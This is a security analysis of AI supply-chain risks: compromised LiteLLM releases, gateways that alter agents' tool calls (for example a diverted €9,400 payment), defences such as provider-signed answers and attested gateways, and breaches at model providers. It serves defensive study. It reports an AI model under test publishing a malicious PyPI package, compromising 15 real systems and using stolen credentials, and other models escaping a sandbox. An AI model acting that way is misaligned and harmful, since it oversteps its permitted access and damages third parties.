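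SLSA advises users to compare the source repository in a provenance record with the one they expect, because somebody may build a package from an unofficial copy. That check could have stopped version 1.107.0, but only if the record had included the repository the workflow fetched its code from. GitHub's signed identity normally contains the repository where the workflow is stored. For LiteLLM this is project-releaser, which was the expected repository in October too. The record would need a separate entry identifying the source of the code, preferably by permanent ID.

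Users could also have compared the package with LiteLLM's public source code. Singh did this for the October release and found five edited files and an added folder. The folder was missing from the source archive on PyPI, so the only trace of the attack there was one line in a configuration file, which set the build program to include the folder in the finished package. No public version of LiteLLM's code contained that line.

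An automatic check would have had trouble with this comparison, because LiteLLM's legitimate releases did not match their source exactly either. Four of the five edits were harmless changes that earlier releases also contained. The v1.107.0 tag also pointed to code labelled 1.108.0, and the package was mostly built from a later state of the code. A check that required an exact match would have rejected good releases along with the bad one, and users would soon have turned it off. LiteLLM could make this check practical by publishing exactly what it tags.

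Reproducible builds go further. The developer fixes everything that can affect the result, such as the compiler version and the timestamps, so that anyone who builds the same source code gets an identical file. An independent party then builds each release from the public source and compares hashes. In October the hashes would have differed, because the malicious packages contained three files that the public source could not produce. Reproducible builds are harder to set up for LiteLLM than for a small Python library, because part of its code is in Rust and it ships seven builds for different systems. The independent builder must also use its own copy of the build instructions, because running the altered workflow from project-releaser would have reproduced the malware.

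A simpler rule would have worked without provenance. Malicious releases of LiteLLM in March and October, and of agent-framework in November, all used a file that runs when Python starts. An installer could refuse a new version that adds such a file until a person has looked at it. Some legitimate packages use start-up files, so the rule would cause false alarms, but these should be rare for a package that has never had such a file. A one-day waiting period would also have kept out version 1.107.0.

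An independent reviewer at LiteLLM could have stopped the release only if the owner's token could not overrule them. The restricted approvals on project-releaser worked until the attacker switched them off. If a change to that protection had alerted someone outside the GitHub organisation, and that person had been awake to read the alert, LiteLLM would have had a chance to act before publication.

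### Why the hardening after March did not help

In April, between the two attacks, LiteLLM announced a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments, stronger security checks and a clearer separation between development and release.

| Measure after March | What it protects against | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Theft of a permanent PyPI credential | The attacker used the official workflow |
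| Separate release repository | Changes to releases by anyone who can edit the main code | The owner's token gave access to both |
| Isolated build environments | A compromised tool in one step stealing secrets from another | The attacker added new workflows to collect secrets |
| Signed images | Changes after signing | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Fixed version tags on Docker Hub | Replacement of an existing release | Version 1.107.0 was a new release |
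| Outside audit and bug bounty | Flaws in the gateway's code | The attacker entered with a valid key |

The company also worked on the product itself. In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer report that it made 79 security fixes in one month, 23 of them to how the software protects credentials and other sensitive data, and that a Director of Security joined. These fixes could not make up for a live master key to an experimental system outside the release pipeline.

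The measures made the attack harder. Without them, one stolen upload credential might have been enough, as it was in March. In October the attacker needed an owner's token, failed to get a change approved and had to disable a protection to continue. But all the measures on GitHub depended on settings that an owner could change, so they could not stop an attacker who had stolen an owner's token.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

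LiteLLM immediately locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was sure of. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, because it assumed that the attacker had copied them all. Of these changes, revoking the tokens most directly repairs the original mistake, provided that the company also checks that the old ones no longer work.

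In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM explains why the March hardening did not prevent a second malicious release and makes further commitments. The company had already replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. It announced the new key through GitHub, where the attacker had held an owner's token until days before. GitHub did not mark the change as "verified" until 30 October. LiteLLM then also published the key's fingerprint, which gives users another way to check the key.

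Since 15 November, starting with a development version of 1.111.0, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key. The workflow obtains a short-lived certificate that contains its identity, signs the release with a temporary key and then discards the key. An intruder can no longer steal a permanent signing key and use it elsewhere, but could still make the official workflow sign a malicious release.

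On 27 October, *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) announced a private registry for urgent fixes. Enterprise customers on LiteLLM's private releases had escaped the October attack, so a separate channel can also limit how far a malicious public release spreads. It offers no protection if an attacker can use the same stolen identity to publish to both channels. The security firm Trail of Bits has also examined LiteLLM's code in a programme it runs with OpenAI. That review may remove flaws from the gateway, but it does not address how releases are approved.

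LiteLLM's instructions for checking an image would still not detect an attack like October's, in which an intruder redirected the official workflow to a hostile repository. The command from the 4 December release, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), confirms that the official workflow on the main branch of project-releaser signed the image, but does not check which repository supplied the code.

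## Gateways that change the model's answer

An attacker who takes over a gateway, for instance through a malicious release of LiteLLM, can change any request or answer that passes through it, as well as steal keys. A dishonest operator can make the same changes without malware.

Encryption does not stop a gateway from changing the model's answer, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway and a second one runs from there to the provider. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, confirms only that the agent has reached the address its owner entered, which is the gateway's. Both connections work as designed, but the agent cannot use either to check that the answer it receives is the one the model produced. Stricter certificate checks would only confirm the gateway's identity more reliably.

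A request may also pass through several gateways. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) relays an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access to a model from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from a larger aggregator, which uses the commercial gateway OpenRouter to reach the company that hosts the model. Each of these businesses can read and alter the traffic, but the developer chose only the first.

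### One changed account number

In the earlier example, a gateway diverted the payment of a €9,400 invoice by changing only one field of the tool call, the payee's account number.

| Field in the tool call | As the model produced it | As the agent received it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | release_payment | release_payment |
| Payee's account | ends in 4417 | ends in 9062 |
| Amount | €9,400 | €9,400 |
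| Invoice | 2026-311 | 2026-311 |

The altered call passes every check in the agent's program. A better-trained model would not have helped, because the model gave the right account number. Asking the model to confirm the number would not help either, because the question and reply would travel through the same gateway.

The gateway can also alter the request. If it changes the account number in the invoice text, the model will copy the wrong number into its tool call. The provider's record of the answer will match what the agent received, so to find the change, an investigator would have to compare the request the agent sent with the one the provider received.

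### How often gateways tamper

Liu and colleagues tested 428 gateways. They bought access to 28 on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected the other 400, all free, from public online communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, they ran a coding agent through each gateway in a sealed test environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also sent their own credentials through the gateways as bait.

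Nine gateways, one paid and eight free, put malicious code into tool calls. The researchers counted a gateway only if it had changed a call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. Seventeen free gateways led to someone later using planted credentials for Amazon's cloud, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. Two of the nine tampered only under certain conditions. A short test would have missed this tampering, so other gateways in the sample may have tampered unnoticed.

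Tampering affected 2% of the free gateways and one of the 28 paid ones (3.6%). The true rate for paid gateways could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, so the sample is too small to show whether paying makes a customer safer. The figures also provide little evidence about gateways that a large company runs itself or buys under contract, because the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded enterprise services.

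In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) found no injected code in responses from 20 gateways that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, half of them below the official price. They asked for code and set-up instructions and screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses.

This result is compatible with the earlier one. If 2.1% of all gateways tampered, as in the sample of 428, about 65% of random selections of 20 would contain no tampering gateway. The November selection was not random, because it covered only services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal. The researchers also sent only single requests, which contained no credentials to steal and ran no tools.

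Wu and colleagues found other irregularities, including answers that differed from the official ones, possibly because some services substituted a cheaper model. Four gateways returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. An agent that executes every valid tool call would have run these calls, so its program should reject any tool call that arrives when the request disabled tools.

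Five gateways also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than the official service did for identical requests. At one of them, account balances showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. The gateway may have added its own instructions to each request or inflated the count. Added instructions would be worse for the payments agent, because they would influence which invoices it pays.

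### What altered answers achieve

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage an altered answer can do by running their own gateway between agents and five models. Three were commercial (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two were publicly downloadable (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). The gateway altered the part of each answer that the agent would execute.

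The first test used real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. The model returned an edit that fixed the bug, and the gateway changed the edit so that it also opened a security hole. In one case, a single altered line made Django stop neutralising text from users before displaying it, which would let an attacker run scripts in other visitors' browsers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applied the edit, ran the tests and reported that the fix was verified.

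On bugs that allowed such an edit, a hidden security test failed in 69.0% of the tampered runs, compared with 10.5% of runs without tampering. The paper's introduction says the public tests still passed in these cases, but its results do not support that, because the public tests passed in only 51.7% of the tampered runs. The share of tampered runs in which a security hole got past the public tests must therefore lie between 20.7% and 51.7%.

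The second test used 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Of all the solutions, 62.4% passed the public tests, and 99.7% of those contained the weakness. About 62% of all solutions therefore looked correct but were unsafe.

Luo and colleagues ran the attack on the Agent Security Bench, which tests agents in ten professional roles. On average over the five models, the altered answer made the agent do what the attacker wanted in 89.1% of tasks. The rate ranged from 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% for MiniMax-M2.5. Direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of tasks. The researchers warn against treating this as a ranking of the two attacks, since prompt injection has to get the model to comply, while a gateway changes the answer directly.

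The closest match to the payments agent is a set of banking tasks in AgentDojo, another benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, altered tool calls succeeded in 81.2% of these tasks. The researchers then tried four defences designed for prompt injection and adapted their attack to the strongest one. The success rate stayed between 75.8% and 81.2%. These defences check for harmful instructions or actions, but a transfer to an unfamiliar account can look ordinary.

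The built-in permission settings of four coding agents blocked none of the malicious tool calls that Fu, Li and colleagues injected in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). They wrote 400 calls and injected each into three programming tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for every setting they tested on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They left out the mode in which Claude Code repeatedly asks a person for approval, so the result applies to agents that work without a person approving their actions.

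Some of those settings gave less protection than they appeared to. Claude Code's planning mode tells the model not to change anything, but that instruction can't stop a call that the gateway adds afterwards. Other modes ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same gateway. The payments agent's €10,000 limit would still hold under this kind of attack because the agent's own code enforces it.

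Fu and colleagues also tested two protections on Claude Code. A list of permitted web domains and software packages stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the gateway altered the answer. A second model that reviewed the calls, and was reached without the gateway, stopped between 39% and 64%. Roughly half of the calls that one of the four reviewing models blocked were harmless.

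Liu and colleagues had reported a much better result for such a list, which blocked every injected call in their main test. But those calls all fetched something from a forbidden domain or installed a forbidden package, whereas many of the July calls wrote bad code. The list blocked nothing in Liu's tests when the attacker knew about it. A list suits payments better than programming, because a company knows its suppliers' account numbers in advance and the number ending in 9062 is not among them. The program would still have to match each account to its invoice, or the gateway could send one supplier's money to another.

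### Taking over an honest gateway

Luo and colleagues argue that the arrangement itself creates the weakness, even when every operator is honest. An honest operator can lose control of a gateway or unknowingly pass traffic to a dishonest operator.

Liu and colleagues put badly protected gateways on the internet as decoys, and strangers began sending other people's traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and received 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was already running commands without asking for approval. The developers had no obvious way to know that their requests had reached a decoy.

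A company that runs its own gateway avoids resellers but must protect the gateway's administrator key, called the master key in LiteLLM. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a series of flaws through which an ordinary user could become an administrator, run code on the server and inject tool calls into agents such as Claude Code. LiteLLM had fixed all of them by version 1.83.14, released on 25 April 2026.

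The same flaws exposed the master key, and installing the patched version does not change that key. Somebody who copied it in March could log in to the patched gateway as an administrator in May. Administrators can choose where a gateway sends its requests, so the intruder could use this normal setting to send the payments agent's traffic to another server and alter the answers there. After installing the patch, the company also has to replace the master key and every provider key stored on the gateway, and check the settings for changes.

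Intruders can get into some gateways without stealing a key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that Wiz found 294 gateways open to anyone who tried the default key, 191 of which required no key at all. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* records about 3,900 requests from 73 IP addresses to LiteLLM's administrator functions, including guesses at default keys. Crosley describes a flaw, fixed in August, that let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to a server of the user's choice.

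### Answers signed by the provider

If the provider signed each answer, the agent could detect a change no matter who controlled the gateway. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sending domain signs a message and the recipient's server checks the signature.

Signing the whole answer fails because honest gateways also change it. They reorder fields, remove spaces and reassemble answers that arrive in pieces. If a gateway swaps the amount and the account number in a tool call, the call still orders the same payment, but its bytes are different. A signature over the original bytes would no longer be valid, and the agent would reject a legitimate payment.

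Luo and colleagues therefore sign only what determines the agent's actions: each tool call's identifier, name and parameters, the order of the calls, and the field that gives the reason the model stopped. Their system, sign-c, first puts these into a standard form that does not depend on spacing or field order. For every answer, a program at the provider computes

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s is the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and c is the set of tool calls. The function κ converts its input to a standard form, and H is a cryptographic hash function. The provider signs the resulting hash b with its private key. A small program next to the agent recomputes b from the request it sent and the tool calls it received. It lets the agent act only if the two values match and the signature is valid.

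If the gateway replaces the account ending in 4417, the hash of the tool calls no longer matches and the payment does not go out. If it alters the invoice on the way to the model, the hash of the request doesn't match. The agent's side also signs its requests, so the provider can reject an altered one before it reaches the model. If the gateway repeats last week's genuine payment, the session and turn don't match.

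A gateway could remove the signature. The checking program must therefore be set up in advance to treat an unsigned answer from this provider as a failure. It also needs the provider's public key from a source outside the gateway's control, such as the provider's website. A dishonest gateway can still refuse to forward anything, but the customer will notice.

In the researchers' tests, sign-c rejected every altered answer and none of 694 honest ones, in which only spacing and field order had changed. The tests did not cover answers that arrive in pieces or conversion between providers' formats, which is LiteLLM's main purpose. The false-alarm rate for many real gateways is therefore unknown.

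Signing, checking and the optional encryption cause negligible delay. They added 2.97 milliseconds to a median response time of 17,796 milliseconds, or 0.0167%, and would add 0.3% to a one-second response.

The signature does not cover ordinary text, so it does not protect an agent that acts on the model's prose. Nor does it show that the answer was right. If white text on a white background in a PDF causes the model to pay the wrong account, the provider will sign that tool call like any other. The gateway can also still read every invoice unless the customer uses the encryption as well.

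The main obstacle to provider signatures is that customers cannot introduce them on their own. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and in July Fu and colleagues were still calling for providers to guarantee the integrity of their answers. Luo's team told Anthropic and other affected suppliers about the problem and proposed a fix. Providers would need a key pair and would have to sign each answer. They could send the signature in an extra header that older software ignores.

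### A gateway its operator cannot read

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a design that needs nothing from the provider. It runs the gateway's message-handling part in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a computer designed to stop the computer's operator, and even its operating system, from reading or changing anything inside.

The customer needs proof that the gateway runs this way, which the hardware provides through attestation. The hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the program loaded into the protected area, and signs a statement containing that hash. The customer can trace the signature to the company behind the platform. The statement also includes a fresh random number from the customer, which prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. It contains the key of the current encrypted connection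 as well, which proves that the connection ends inside the protected area.

A small program next to the agent checks all of this before it sends any invoice. Attested gateways existed before AEGIS, but the customer could check them only after handing over the data.

Inside the protected area, AEGIS decrypts the request and sends it unchanged to one of the providers fixed in the measured program. The operator cannot add a provider without changing the measurement. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account are handled outside the protected area, where the operator can see token counts, message sizes and times but not the content of messages. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked every type of tampering and theft that Liu and colleagues had described and added about six milliseconds per request.

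Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result has the expected measurement. AEGIS keeps this feasible by limiting the protected part to 851 lines. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code to test whether AI coding agents could review it, one agent found eight and the other found all ten. To stay that small, AEGIS passes messages on in each provider's own format, so a company that uses its gateway to avoid writing separate code for each provider would lose that benefit.

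The guarantee also depends on the hardware, and Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. In October 2025, academic researchers published one such attack, called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory connection and extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker can use to forge the proof the customer relies on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a gateway operator has if the server is in its own building. A server rented from a large cloud company is safer in this respect, if the customer trusts that company.

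The two defences ask different things of the parties involved:

| | Provider-signed answers | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Signs every answer and publishes its key | Nothing |
| Gateway operator | Passes the signature on | Runs published code on suitable hardware |
| Agent's owner | Installs a checking program with the provider's key | Installs a checking program with the expected measurement |
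| Can the operator read the invoices? | Yes, unless the customer adds encryption | No, if the hardware holds |

The payments company could use AEGIS today if its gateway operator agreed. Provider signatures would also expose changes made by any other gateway between the company and its provider, but the company has to wait for the provider to offer them.

### Connecting directly to the provider

A company could make both defences unnecessary by removing the gateway and connecting directly to the provider. Luo and colleagues largely concede this. In their comparison of designs, a direct connection protects the answer without any new cryptography, and its only drawback is that the company loses the gateway's functions.

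The objection is sound for the payments agent, which uses one model and so gains little from a gateway that translates between many. A direct connection would remove one company that can read its invoices and one machine that can redirect its payments. The agent could no longer switch to another provider automatically during an outage, but paying a few invoices late usually costs less than sending a payment to a thief.

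The objection is weaker for companies that use many models, want to keep provider keys away from individual programs, or work in countries that a provider does not serve. It also assumes that customers can tell which connections are direct. Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues count Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service as routers. A company that reaches Claude through Bedrock has a secure connection to Amazon, but it cannot use TLS to check what happens between Amazon's endpoint and the model. A big cloud company is far less likely to tamper with answers than an anonymous reseller, but customers must rely on the cloud company's reputation and contract because they cannot check the answers for tampering.

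Signatures would also help settle disputes after a payment has gone wrong. TLS protects an answer only in transit and leaves no lasting proof of what the provider sent. If the payments company and its provider later disagree about who produced the account number ending in 9062, each has only its own log, which it could have altered. If the tool call were signed, the company, its bank or a court could use the provider's public key to check whether the number came from the provider.

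## Breaches at a model provider and its suppliers

Even without a gateway, the model provider can read the payments agent's invoices, because its machines must decrypt each request before the model can process it. An attacker who breaks into the provider may get the same data.

### What a provider holds

Mistral AI, a French model provider, collects customers' names, email addresses, billing addresses and invoices, and the "input" they send to its models, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Under its *Additional Terms*, it also monitors how customers use its products, to enforce its policies and keep the products secure. Providers may store uploaded files, datasets for training or testing models, and logs of requests and answers. Some also hold keys to customers' own systems to fetch data from them.

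An intruder who can only read this data is limited to what customers have sent. The payments agent's requests would include invoices, balances and suppliers' account numbers, which are enough to write the kind of fraudulent letter about new bank details described earlier.

An intruder who controls the serving system (the machines that run the model and return its answers) can change an account number in a tool call, as a dishonest gateway can, but could also request data that the agent had not sent. A false tool call could query the supplier database, and the agent's program would run the query and send the result to the provider in its next request. By repeating this, the intruder could copy the whole supplier list without the database password. Signed answers would not help if the intruder could make the provider's program sign the false tool calls. The intruder might also alter the model,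 which would affect its answers even after the break-in ended.

### Mixpanel

Model providers use suppliers that their customers did not choose. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used platform.openai.com, the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an intruder had exported a dataset. The attack began with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

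Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and the next day OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The data could include a user's name, email address, approximate location, browser, operating system, referring website, and account or organisation ID. It did not include chats, requests to the models, passwords, keys or payment details. If the payments company had been an OpenAI customer, this breach would not have exposed its bank statements.

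The thief could still use the data for phishing. For example, the payments company's developer might receive an email that addresses her by name, quotes the company's organisation ID and warns of a login from an unfamiliar city. The email links to a copy of OpenAI's website that asks for her current key before she can replace it. If she enters the key, the thief can send requests at the company's expense and, depending on the key's permissions, may be able to open files the company has uploaded, which the original breach did not expose.

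OpenAI warned customers about such messages and recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This protects the developer's account but not a key she has already given away, because programs use keys without a second check. OpenAI's reminder that it never asks for keys by email, text or chat is more useful for preventing that.

The thief had at least 16 days to use the data before OpenAI received a copy and could identify whom to warn. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel, which prevents another leak through that company but does not recover the stolen data.

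### Mistral's Python client

In May 2026 attackers reached a model provider's customers through its client library, the package that developers install to call its models. TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, was spreading a worm that researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, explains that the malware steals credentials and uses them to spread to every package they give access to. LiteLLM reports that the campaign affected more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. They included 42 from TanStack, which makes libraries for building websites, and 65 from the automation company UiPath.

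The worm reached Mistral through a TanStack package, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The company traced the attack to a developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The compromised version of its Python library, mistralai 2.4.6, was on PyPI for two to four hours from shortly after midnight UTC on 12 May.

Mistral's project already used trusted publishing, the method LiteLLM adopted after March. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the upload bypassed trusted publishing and that the public repository contained no commit, tag or release run for version 2.4.6. Mistral's advisory does not identify the credential the attackers used. They may have used an old upload token, since setting up trusted publishing on PyPI does not cancel a project's existing tokens.

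The malicious code ran only on Linux and only when a program loaded the library. It downloaded a second program, named transformers.pyz to resemble a popular AI library, and ran it in the background to steal cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and keys. On machines that appeared to be in certain regions, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. The npm versions of Mistral's library did nothing because they referred to a file the attackers had left out.

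A simple installer check for new start-up files would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework releases, but it would have missed this one because the attackers put their code in an ordinary library file. A one-day waiting period would have kept this release out.

LiteLLM was not affected this time because it never loads mistralai. It sends requests to Mistral over HTTP using a general-purpose library called httpx. The attackers had compromised mistralai, not Mistral's servers, so programs that contacted the servers without the library never ran the malicious code. A developer who calls the servers directly this way still depends on httpx, but mistralai uses httpx too, so dropping mistralai removes one package and adds none. The developer then has to write the code that builds requests and handles errors, but the payments agent needs little of it because it sends one kind of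 request to one model.

PyPI responded by quarantining the whole mistralai project, which also stopped users from installing its clean versions. GitLab's advisory, dated 18 May, still lists the project as quarantined. A company that rebuilt its agent during the quarantine would have needed its own copy of an earlier version.

### A model that published malware

In July 2026 the model provider Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, a model it was testing, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

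The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access. But an outside company had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet.

The model found a document telling a fictional company's new developers to install a PyPI package that did not exist. Anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so the model created an email address and a PyPI account and uploaded a malicious package with that name. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get into the company's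 database.

A company runs the same risk if its own installation guide names a package that isn't on PyPI, because an ordinary criminal can register the name. The company can prevent this by registering the name first or by making its installer fetch the package only from a private registry.

Anthropic first described the incident as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model, because the model's written reasoning treated the internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the model from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The company now calls the behaviour reckless and misaligned. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%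 of the time.

Closing the network connection would therefore have prevented this incident but would not have corrected the model's behaviour. Anthropic ran the test without the safeguards it adds to its public models, and found that one public model's safeguards would have blocked the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic had started its review after a similar case at OpenAI. Several OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment through an unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

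Anthropic's test involved no customer data, so contract terms on privacy or retention would have made no difference. The payments company would have needed the same protections it would need against any malicious package, such as a lock file and a waiting period.

### Confirmed thefts from providers

Thieves took customers' AI conversations from Fireworks AI, an American hosted provider with more than 10,000 customers, in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two break-ins that month. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group stole account details, billing data and secrets. In the second, on 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through the cloud company that hosted them, and took datasets and more billing records.

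Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that the stolen data included transcripts of chats with its AI assistant. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent them to Fireworks to classify how its customers used AI. The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces. Most transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace, and none contained the results of tool calls. A similar theft from the payments agent's provider could be far worse, because bank statements and supplier records reach the model mostly as results of tool calls.

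The Fireworks breach spread to customers that had given the company keys to their own systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relays Uber's account that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off. At least 7,870 people in three states were affected, according to state notices cited in Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding agents. The records contained working credentials, which led to a tampered version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

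Fireworks attributes the attack to an LLMjacking group. These groups usually want access to models, so the thieves probably had little interest in driver's licences. Google's investigators have seen such groups run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day at a single victim.

Researchers at the security company Dragos discovered the second set of thefts by planting fake secrets in prompts to widely used AI services. From July to November 2026, they sent about two million prompts, each containing fake secrets such as a key to an empty Amazon cloud account or a unique web address. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so any attempt to use it would show which provider's traffic had leaked.

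*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the bait exposed breaches at three providers. None of them knew until Dragos contacted them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026). Three is a minimum, because the method detects only thieves who try the secrets they find. It would have missed someone who copied bank statements and ignored the fake keys.

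The gateway OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, so customers who use a provider without going through OpenRouter cannot check whether it is one of the three.

Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the AI platform 302.ai left more than 144,000 chat logs in open storage. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal read them, so this exposure is weaker evidence than a theft would be.

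| Incident | Customers' prompts or chats | Models or answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messaging, disclosed to staff in 2023 | No theft reported | No tampering reported |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Not taken | Not affected |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Customer data still under review on 16 July | No evidence of tampering with public models |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Stored chat transcripts taken | Unfinished models copied, no altered answers reported |
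| Three unnamed providers, 2026 | Prompts taken | No altered answers reported |

None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of customers' prompts from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or a confirmed takeover of a major provider's serving system. The closest case is Fireworks, where the intruder ran an unauthorised program on development machines.

That record is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion into its messaging system about 15 months before the public learned of it in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Altered model answers would also be harder to discover than stolen keys, because a false account number in a valid tool call triggers no alert.

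Customers should also expect the first notice of a breach to be incomplete. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which Notion found to contain only synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and Notion informed the affected customers on 9 November. By then Notion had deleted its data at Fireworks, but too late to prevent the theft. Regulators set deadlines for reporting breaches, but the payments company should not wait for a notice before it questions a supplier's new bank details.

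### Retention limits and zero retention

A retention limit is a provider's commitment to delete prompts and answers after a set time, such as 30 days. Under zero data retention, the provider does not routinely store them after processing the request.

The benefit depends on what the intruder can reach. If a provider keeps requests for R days, and an intruder can read both its logs and its live traffic for D days, the intruder sees R + D days of requests. A company that sends bank statements every day would lose the following:

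| What the intruder does | With 30-day retention | With zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the stored logs once | 30 days of requests | Nothing |
| Reads logs and live traffic for 90 days | 120 days of requests | 90 days of requests |
| Uses the provider's key to the company's file store | Every statement in the store | Every statement in the store |

Zero retention therefore fully protects against a quick theft of logs, but it reduces the loss by only a quarter if the intruder watches live traffic for three months. A single request can also reveal much more than a day's business, because it may include a statement that lists a year of payments.

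The Fireworks breach fits the first row. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's bulletin, which reports that the service that answers requests keeps no data by default and that there is no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from it. Customers lost data that Fireworks had stored for them, including parts of datasets. The bulletin is the company's own account of an investigation that was still under way.

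Zero retention often covers less than a customer assumes. It does not apply to billing records or to files that the customer asks the provider to keep. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a summary of changes to Mistral's terms, lists a clarification that a retention opt-out for other products does not cover Labs or Preview models. If the payments company tried a preview model on real statements, its opt-out would not apply. Courts can also override ordinary retention limits. For several months in 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep data it would normally have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

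A provider may also break its promise not to retain prompts. Dragos found that companies had read and passed on prompts even when the request asked for zero retention. OpenRouter then withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model) and will restore it only after they pass a test. A gateway can request zero retention, but it relies on the provider to comply.

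Under zero retention, the provider keeps no record to compare with the agent's log after a payment goes wrong. Unless the provider signed its answers, the payments company could not show whether a gateway had changed the account number.

### Audit reports

Providers often support their security promises with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer data and procedures for deleting it. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of these controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

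A Type 2 report is useful to the payments company if it covers the exact service the agent uses and the auditor tested deletion. It can then support a claim that the provider normally deletes bank statements on time. It cannot prove that nobody copied one, and it covers a period that ended before the customer read it. A report may also list the provider's own suppliers without covering their controls. Mixpanel and the cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines were suppliers to model providers, so a customer should check which suppliers are listed and how the auditor treated them.

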